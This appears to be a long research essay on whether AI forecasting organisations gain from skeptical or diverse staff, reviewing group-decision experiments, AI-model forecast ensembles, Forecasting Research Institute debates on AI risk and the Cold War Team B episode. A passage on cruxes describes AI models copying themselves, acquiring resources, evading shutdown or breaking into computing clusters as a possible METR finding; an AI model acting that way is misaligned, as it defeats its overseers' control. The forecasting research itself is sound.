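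Some of the benefit may not come from differences between people. Satopää and colleagues had found that the project's forecasters disagreed largely because they used different information. In 2021, Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers found that training, teams and elite teams all helped partly by reducing noise, meaning scatter in people's judgments that is unrelated to the outcome. Teams can reduce noise without diverse views, since a colleague with the same outlook can still catch a careless forecast.

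Open-mindedness is also easy to confuse with viewpoint diversity. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge were among the traits that predicted accuracy across 743 of the project's forecasters and 199 events. An organisation could hire open-minded people who all hold the same view of AI, or people with varied views who never change their minds. The tournament data link open-mindedness to accuracy but give no reason to prefer either staff.

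### Hidden profiles

Staff in an AI forecasting organisation often know different things. One person may follow the supply of chips while another has spent months watching models cheat on tests. Psychologists study how well groups combine such knowledge by giving them a task called a hidden profile. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong answer, and each member also knows some facts that the others don't. The group can see which answer is right only by pooling these separate facts.

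Groups are bad at pooling facts that are scattered among their members. In the original experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups and found that groups with scattered facts (a "hidden profile") were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information.

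Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for choosing the best candidate and gave each characteristic a numerical rating, so that nobody could disagree about what counted as good. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Part of the difficulty is that people can share only what they remember.

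Stasser and Titus gave some groups facts that split the members between two wrong options, expecting the disagreement to bring out the missing information. Only 12% of these groups found the right answer, compared with 24% of groups whose facts all favoured the same wrong option.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tried again with a better design. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Every candidate had ten attributes, but in most groups each member saw only six of them:

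| Candidate | Each member saw | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or D | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Candidate C is clearly the best, but most people who read only one member's sheet preferred someone else. The researchers asked each student for a first choice and used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. An earlier experiment had used three candidates, so if a group's three members each chose a different one, one member had to be right. This experiment used four, so all three members could choose different candidates and all be wrong.

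| Group | Chose the right pilot |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Preferences differed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Preferences differed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The 26% is the most interesting figure for anyone thinking of hiring a skeptic, because it suggests that dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong, but the evidence for it is thin. The gap between 7% and 26% has a p-value of 0.044, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. If one more of the like-minded groups had picked the right pilot, the p-value would have been about 0.11.

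Having a member who was right made a larger difference, and the evidence for this effect is stronger. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign students to prefer Candidate C, and those who preferred C may have been better at the task.

Disagreement seems to have worked mainly by keeping people talking. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while like-minded groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Members of one like-minded group stated their preferences, saw that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any facts. An organisation might therefore get some of the benefit by making staff go through the evidence before anyone gives an opinion.

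Groups with one dissenter solved the problem 44% of the time, about as often as groups in which all three members disagreed (43%). But one person is a third of a group of three, so a lone skeptic may not have the same effect on a staff of twenty.

Hidden-profile experiments also exaggerate how often groups go wrong, because experimenters arrange the facts so that the ones everyone knows are misleading. In ordinary work, the widely known evidence usually points in roughly the right direction.

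### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that asking someone to play the skeptic is a poor substitute for having a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. They learned that two others agreed with them that it should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and B's were the same for both groups.

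In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had participants list their thoughts after hearing a devil's advocate or an authentic dissenter. They report that the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for what they already believed. The arguments were identical, so the difference came from whether listeners thought the speaker meant them.

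Perhaps people discounted the devil's advocate because they didn't know what the advocate really thought. Nemeth and colleagues tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to hold the assigned view and one known to reject it. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate who really believed the argument. Nemeth explained that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending" in an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

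These experiments measured thoughts and proposals, and more ideas do not guarantee a more accurate forecast. They also compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, while many organisations have to choose between an assigned critic and none. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment on advocacy in team decisions, compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make those decisions harder to carry out.

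Other methods of assigning dissent have had mixed results. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested a procedure in which members argued for assigned options. It brought out more information than free discussion, but the groups' decisions did not improve significantly with practice.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested both genuine and assigned dissent in one experiment, with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. Groups normally look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Since the participants were working adults, this is probably the most useful of the laboratory results for an employer. Together with the others, it suggests that an assigned critic is better than nothing but not as good as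 a colleague who disagrees. However, an organisation worried about knowledge leakage can assign a critic without hiring anyone whose aims differ from its own.

Real disagreement can also turn into dislike. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) combined 116 studies of conflict in 8,880 groups. Groups with more personal conflict tended to perform worse. Conflict about the work itself had no strong relationship with performance on average, but it was associated with better performance where it was less likely to come with personal conflict. These findings give modest support to the idea that arguments make teams better. Most of the studies are correlational, so poor performance may also have caused some of the conflict.

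### Politically mixed groups

Disagreement about AI risk may resemble political disagreement more than a dispute over pilots, since it involves values and loyalties as well as facts. Shi, Teplitskiy, Duede and Evans (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, studied the editors of Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from whether that person mostly edited liberal or conservative topics, and checked this measure with a survey. Articles edited by politically balanced teams had higher quality ratings than those edited by one-sided teams. The link was strongest for political articles but also appeared in science. Balanced teams debated longer and cited Wikipedia's rules more often.

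The editors chose which articles to work on, so the study can't show that balance caused the articles' quality. Important articles may attract both more careful work and editors from both sides. Editors who dislike arguing with opponents can also leave a page, so those who stay are probably unusually good at it. An employer who hires for balance doesn't benefit from this self-selection.

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, ran experiments in which people answered factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to get wrong in different directions. Participants saw answers from members of their own party and could then revise their own. The like-minded groups became more accurate rather than more extreme, and the two parties' answers moved closer together. The groups therefore didn't need political diversity for this kind of learning. However, participants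 exchanged numbers without discussing them, and the questions had known answers, which gives people who are far off a good reason to revise their answers.

In a related experiment in 2018, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola asked liberals and conservatives to forecast the extent of Arctic sea ice from a NASA graph. Seeing the estimates of a politically mixed group made both sides more accurate. When the screen also showed the logos of the political parties, or the politics of the people giving the estimates, participants learned much less from each other. An AI forecasting organisation whose staff think of one another as "doomers" and "accelerationists" might have the same problem. Hiding names when people first exchange forecasts would be a simple precaution.

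### Mixing AI models

AI forecasters are much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can put the same question to any combination of models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Four were general models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5), and the fifth was a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. The researchers used five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and tried all 101 possible combinations.

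The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers then measured how much the score fell when they left out a model and used the best combination of the others. On their scale, always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Model left out | Loss in average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 points |
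| Specially trained model | about 0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 points |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so alike that either could replace the other. The averaging formula predicts that an accurate forecaster with unusual errors will be hard to replace. The models' prompts already contained the search results, so the benefit of differing forecasts seems to come more from interpreting evidence differently than from finding different evidence.

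The result is less secure than it looks because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking as solid and the exact sizes as a rough guide, but even the ranking could depend on a few questions. The score is logarithmic, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. Suppose that four of the five forecasts put an event at 5%, Grok 4 puts it at 75%, and it happens. The average forecast is 19% with Grok 4 and 5% without it. Including Grok 4 raises the score on this question by 193 points. That adds 1.7 points to the average over 113 questions, so a single lucky dissent could account for Grok 4's whole advantage.

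Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that tests on past events can also be compromised if a model's training data include the outcomes (contamination) or its search results include information from after the forecast date. Aitchison and colleagues addressed contamination by using models whose training data ended before the tournament began.

Models can also read each other's forecasts and revise their own. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from the same tournament. When the three different models had the same information, deliberation reduced their error by about 4%, but it did not help three copies of one model. Extra information did not make the models more accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would pool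 scattered facts better than people do.

Deliberation may still produce less accurate forecasts than simple averaging. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd. Both models became more accurate, but averaging their original forecasts with the human ones improved accuracy more.

The averaging formula holds for both people and models, so in hiring, too, the most valuable addition may be a slightly less accurate forecaster. But employers mostly can't use the same method to find one. Researchers can measure how a model's errors correlate with another's on hundreds of questions before deciding whether to use it, whereas few job applicants have a record like that. An employer has to guess from a person's stated opinions, which may be a poor guide to their errors. Models also feel no discomfort when they disagree, and an organisation can stop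 using one without the risk that it will take what it learned to a competitor.

### Long-range questions and outside advisers

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and forecasters could learn from their scores. Someone who forecasts the effects of AI in 2040 gets no such feedback, and skill on short questions may not carry over. Sharing news can often settle a disagreement about next month's election, but people who disagree about the long-term danger of AI may have already read the same papers. None of the experiments randomly assigned people with opposing views on AI progress or AI risk to mixed or uniform teams and then scored them on long-range questions about AI.

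These studies also don't show whether an organisation would do better with a permanent skeptic on its staff or an outside adviser who reviews its drafts. The laboratory groups met for an hour or two, and the tournament teams were volunteers who worked online under usernames. The choice between a staff skeptic and an adviser affects leakage as well as accuracy, because an adviser would usually learn less about the organisation's unpublished work.

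The closest evidence comes from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, where some people saw other forecasters' numbers but couldn't talk to them. In the middle two weeks of a question, they improved between a seventh and a third as much as teams did, depending on their training. If the same holds for AI questions, an outside skeptic who only submits a probability will add much less than one who argues with the staff about the reasons. An organisation could test this by giving some of its forecasting teams a skeptical colleague and others a skeptical reviewer, then comparing the teams' accuracy and how much confidential material each skeptic needed to see.

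## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk

In a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller study in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who fear AI and people who doubt that it is dangerous spend weeks trying to change each other's minds. Both projects recorded what happened, but neither had a comparison group of like-minded people, so they cannot show whether disagreement improved anybody's forecasts.

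### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration because he was frustrated with debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes four steps, in which opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

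Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published an early adversarial collaboration in 2001. When people read about a politically active woman named Linda, many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought that clearer wording and questions about frequencies (how many of 100 women like Linda?) would remove the error, while Kahneman expected it to persist. The two men agreed on the experiments, with Mellers as arbiter, but still interpreted the results differently.

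Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since argued that the method should become normal practice in disputed areas of social science. The protocols often use a neutral umpire and encourage each side to show it can describe the other's view fairly before the two sides choose a test.

Even successful collaborations rarely end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

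AI risk is also a harder subject for adversarial collaboration than most. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes a typical project, in which researchers tested three rival hypotheses about whether political ideology goes with rigid beliefs. They measured rigidity, defined as a failure to revise beliefs in line with evidence, in 6,181 people. Nobody can run an experiment today on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the institute asked its participants to look for cruxes, meaning events in the next few years that would change their minds.

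### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally updated their forecasts after reading another team's reasoning.

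The experts saw more danger in every area, but the difference was largest for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction due to AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of paid debate hardly narrowed this gap, and critics offered several explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely heard the arguments for AI risk before and had to learn them alongside a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that discussion declined as the tournament went on.

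### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI, and the institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
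| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and one of 2.3% gets 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

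The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Because advances in large language models contributed to all four, the outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. A single ratio of 2 or 4 is modest evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. If the outcomes were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence.

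On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

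Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected from the averaging formula.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The results therefore count against the superforecasters on how fast AI would progress, but they give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of long-term risk.

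### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

The institute's next study, in April and May 2023, tested whether better arguments and more time would bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. Eleven were skeptics about AI risk, including nine superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected the other eleven to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse so severe that humanity does not recover for a million years) above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, recommended some of these concerned participants, and a wider search brought in others, including people from Epoch AI.

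The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The risk skeptics also read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. The median risk skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

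At the start of the study, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median risk skeptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI during the study. GPT-4 had just come out, so these three would probably have lowered their estimates without the study. Among the risk skeptics, five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them.

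Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The choice of participants explains some of it, because the researchers picked risk skeptics who had already heard a round of arguments in the tournament and still kept their forecasts below 1%. A new employee with mild doubts about AI risk might be easier to persuade.

The two sides were closer on some long-range questions. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the risk skeptics). They also gave similar chances that AI would at some point cause extinction, halve the human population or make most people's lives very bad, but disagreed about when:

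| Period in which this first happens | Median concerned participant | Median risk skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median risk skeptic expected this in 2450. Many of those who doubted the risk this century therefore also doubted that change would be fast. They expected clever AI fairly soon but thought robots, factories and institutions would take much longer to change.

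Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the groups reasoned differently. The risk skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the record of more intelligent species driving out less intelligent ones, and thought ordinary historical comparisons were of little use for a technology this new.

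Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what to conclude. One argued that if smart people with good forecasting records are not persuaded by a complicated argument, the argument is probably not good enough. But those records mostly come from short-range geopolitical questions, and in the tournament the superforecasters forecast AI less accurately than the experts did. Another reader thought the concerned side relies on theory because it predicts a break with the past, and anyone who predicts such a break has to explain why it will happen.

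### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and forecast the most promising ones, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each crux, a participant gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

A good crux for one person is likely enough to matter and would change that person's forecast substantially. Suppose someone's probability of catastrophe is u, and would become u₁ if the crux happened and u₀ if it did not. If c is the probability of the crux, its value of information is

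c × K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × K(u₀, u)

where K(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). K measures how much better a forecaster expects to score, on a logarithmic scale, by using the new probability a instead of the old one b. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts catastrophe at 20% and a crux at 35%. Her estimate would rise to 28% if the crux happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, the crux is worth 0.0045 to her. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux gives her about 2% of what there is to know. That would put it among the concerned group's better cruxes.

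To find out whether a crux would bring two people together, the researchers need a measure of disagreement. They use K(p, q) + K(q, p), which simplifies to

(p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Here are the forecasts of the median pair, whom the researchers call Blake (a risk skeptic) and Yael (concerned):

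| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake thought the finding was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected disagreement after 2030 is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is a little over 5% lower than it is now. This would reduce the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point instead.

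Even this small gain depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely METR's finding is. A consistent forecaster expects their future estimate to equal their present one on average, because otherwise they should already have changed it. If Blake and Yael thought the finding equally likely, the expected gap would therefore stay at 22.7 points. It shrinks because Yael thinks the finding is more likely than the compromise figure implies and, if that figure is right, will probably be reassured. An organisation that hopes evidence will bring its staff's forecasts closer together should look for near-term events whose likelihood the staff dispute.

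Some cruxes would push people further apart. Each group's most informative question was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, the question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If this happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median risk skeptic's wouldn't change. For the risk skeptics, the question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

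People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would have little effect on their forecasts, but shortly afterwards several lowered their forecasts because of policy news.

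### Cruxes that events have overtaken

One crux was whether an AI system would solve the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should settle the question, since the hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. The median risk skeptic had given AI a 20% chance of solving one of these problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant had given it 10%. Neither group expected the result to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The median risk skeptic's estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not, and the median concerned participant's would be 20% instead of about 24%.

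Another question was whether AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Coding agents now write programs many times that length, though a strict judge could still dispute "reliably" and "without bugs". Both groups had thought this more likely than not, and it too meant little to the risk skeptics. Global AI investment is nowhere near falling to a quarter of its 2021 level, a drop that would have reassured both groups.

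One crux still in dispute is whether an AI system would be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on one major leaderboard, and casts doubt on papers that claim parity based on past questions. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's description of them as "bullish" about AI beating their benchmark.

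The METR crux may be difficult to settle even in 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's study commented on the forum LessWrong that they couldn't tell how hard the test of avoiding shutdown was meant to be. An AI system might pass by starting new copies of itself when someone turns one off, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters and run there. So Blake and Yael could watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether it counted.

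The questions settled so far are mostly those that participants thought least relevant to risk. AI progress was faster than expected, but the risk skeptics had said in advance that such progress would not persuade them, so it does not mean that the concerned side has won the argument.

### The expert panel and other recent work

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, LEAP, collects views on a larger scale without asking people to persuade each other. The institute plans to run it for three years, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the project's aim as mapping the full spectrum of views on AI and the reasons for them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question, which was about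 AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated questions will let researchers see whether the groups' views converge as evidence comes in.

A survey can only reveal disagreements that its questions allow respondents to express. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, a forum post from 2025, criticises one question for making respondents choose among scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Anyone who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no way to say so, which hides skeptics an organisation might want to hear from. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* record a second problem with the question. It asked panellists to predict which scenario the panel would later choose, but the institute at first reported their answers as direct forecasts of AI progress. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

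Formal adversarial collaborations on AI are still rare. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Rosenberg and colleagues, is a peer-reviewed account of the 2023 study. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of the method, where the original had "potential and pitfalls". *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a looser kind of cooperation. Epoch AI wrote it with AI Digest, which had run a public forecasting survey, and the AI Futures Project, known for a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress surges. Scoring old forecasts together requires people with different expectations to agree on what happened, though not to change their minds.

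### What outside skeptics can contribute

The 2023 study changed few minds for the time it took. Participants spent about 1,200 hours on it if the median hours were typical, not counting the moderators' time. The institute did learn more about the disagreement. It found that near-term economic growth is a poor crux, that demonstrations of dangerous abilities matter to both sides, and that the sides differ more over when AI might do great harm than over whether it ever will. An AI forecasting organisation could use these findings to decide what to measure next.

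Lasting disagreement can also be useful, since it can make an average more accurate. But when views are this far apart, the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. The plain average of the two final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which the researchers used to combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts, gives 1.7%. An organisation that published only one of these figures would hide both the disagreement and its choice of formula.

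The format also limits knowledge leakage. The risk skeptics worked from published essays, each other's arguments and conversations with specialists, and didn't need a job at an AI forecasting organisation or access to an AI model's unpublished scores. Specialists can still accidentally reveal sensitive information in conversation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, lists managing information hazards as one of the design problems.

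Keeping skeptics outside the organisation becomes harder when the most important evidence is confidential. The risk skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and evaluators such as METR may see those demonstrations months before the public does, or in detail that the public never will. An outside skeptic can challenge METR's assumptions and published conclusions, but would need to see a redacted test result to check whether it supports METR's interpretation.

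## Intelligence red teams and competing analysis

Intelligence agencies want critics to challenge their analysis, but critics can't do this properly without seeing secrets. The agencies faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Many use a red team, a group assigned to challenge an organisation's analysis or plans. Whether a red team is right, whether the people in charge listen to it, and whether its work leaks are separate questions, and a team can do well on one and badly on the others.

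### How Team B came about

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies regularly wrote joint forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces, called National Intelligence Estimates. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how the board's chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, proposed that the board first study an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

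Three outside groups examined the agencies' evidence. Two worked on technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, usually called "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. Members of the advisory board actively helped choose the teams, according to the Senate committee. Pipes said in The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals* that he and Bush had picked people who knew about weapons and politics. At the team's first meeting in August 1976, Pipes was still hoping to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran of arms talks with Moscow, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Nitze joined the team's advisory panel.

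The team's report, now public as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly describes the members as "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to decide whether one could make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates implied. When evidence is as ambiguous as this was, one can nearly always make such a case. Asking which view the evidence supported best would have been harder and more useful.

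### What the team saw and concluded

Team B's members received clearance to see the same secret data as the official estimators, and had at most twelve weeks to study it. They concluded that the estimates reflected "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Most American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators supposed that Moscow built missiles mainly to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that within ten years they might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

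Team B lacked important evidence about Soviet research into detecting American submarines without listening for them, because the US Navy kept much of what it knew to itself. The team still found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand" given how much the Soviets had spent, and suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one in secret. But failing to find a weapon is normally evidence against its existence, or at most no evidence either way. The team also sensibly asked that neutral scientists review everything the Navy had.

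### The leak

Bush and the advisory board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had told those involved to keep the matter out of the press. On 26 December 1976 the New York Times published an article about Team B's conclusions, and other papers followed. The Senate committee never found out who was responsible for the leak. It complained that the press accounts were garbled and one-sided, and rejected a claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees".

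Senator Gary Hart thought the leak was part of a campaign to justify new weapons. Senator Malcolm Wallop replied that the committee had hinted, without evidence, that Team B was to blame. The leaker could have been an outsider, a board member or someone inside the agencies, since people in all three groups had seen the material or heard about it. The episode therefore can't show that outside critics are less trustworthy than staff. It illustrates a problem related to the unilateralist's curse, which is that each extra person who learns a secret could decide alone to publish it.

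### Which estimates were wrong

The best account of the outcome is by a former CIA analyst, Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. He had also worked on the arms talks that many of Team B's supporters opposed, which is a reason to read his harsh judgments with some care. Many of the errors he lists are easy to check, though:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
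|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | Perhaps 500 | 235 |
| Mobile SS-16 intercontinental missile | Programme would "continue apace" | No missiles deployed |
| Soviet military spending | Civilian needs would not hold back nuclear forces | Leaders had just slowed spending, and did not speed it up for nine years |
| Soviet power within ten years | Possible direct challenges to the West | Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for disarmament |

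Team B was on firmer ground when it criticised the past. It pointed out that the agencies had estimated the Soviet military budget for 1970 at half its real size, an error they had themselves begun to correct. Garthoff also gives figures for intercontinental missiles that show how badly the official estimates could miss, and that the dissenters in the US Air Force could miss too:

| Forecast | Official or CIA estimate | Air Force estimate | Actual number |
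|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1960–61, for mid-1964 | Up to 400 | Up to 950 | 209 |
| Made in 1964, for mid-1970 | 400–700 | 600–900 | 1,371 |

The Air Force expected more missiles than the CIA did both times. Its dissent made the first forecast worse and would have improved the second, which would still have been far too low. A critic who always dissents in the same direction will seem perceptive whenever the consensus errs in the opposite direction.

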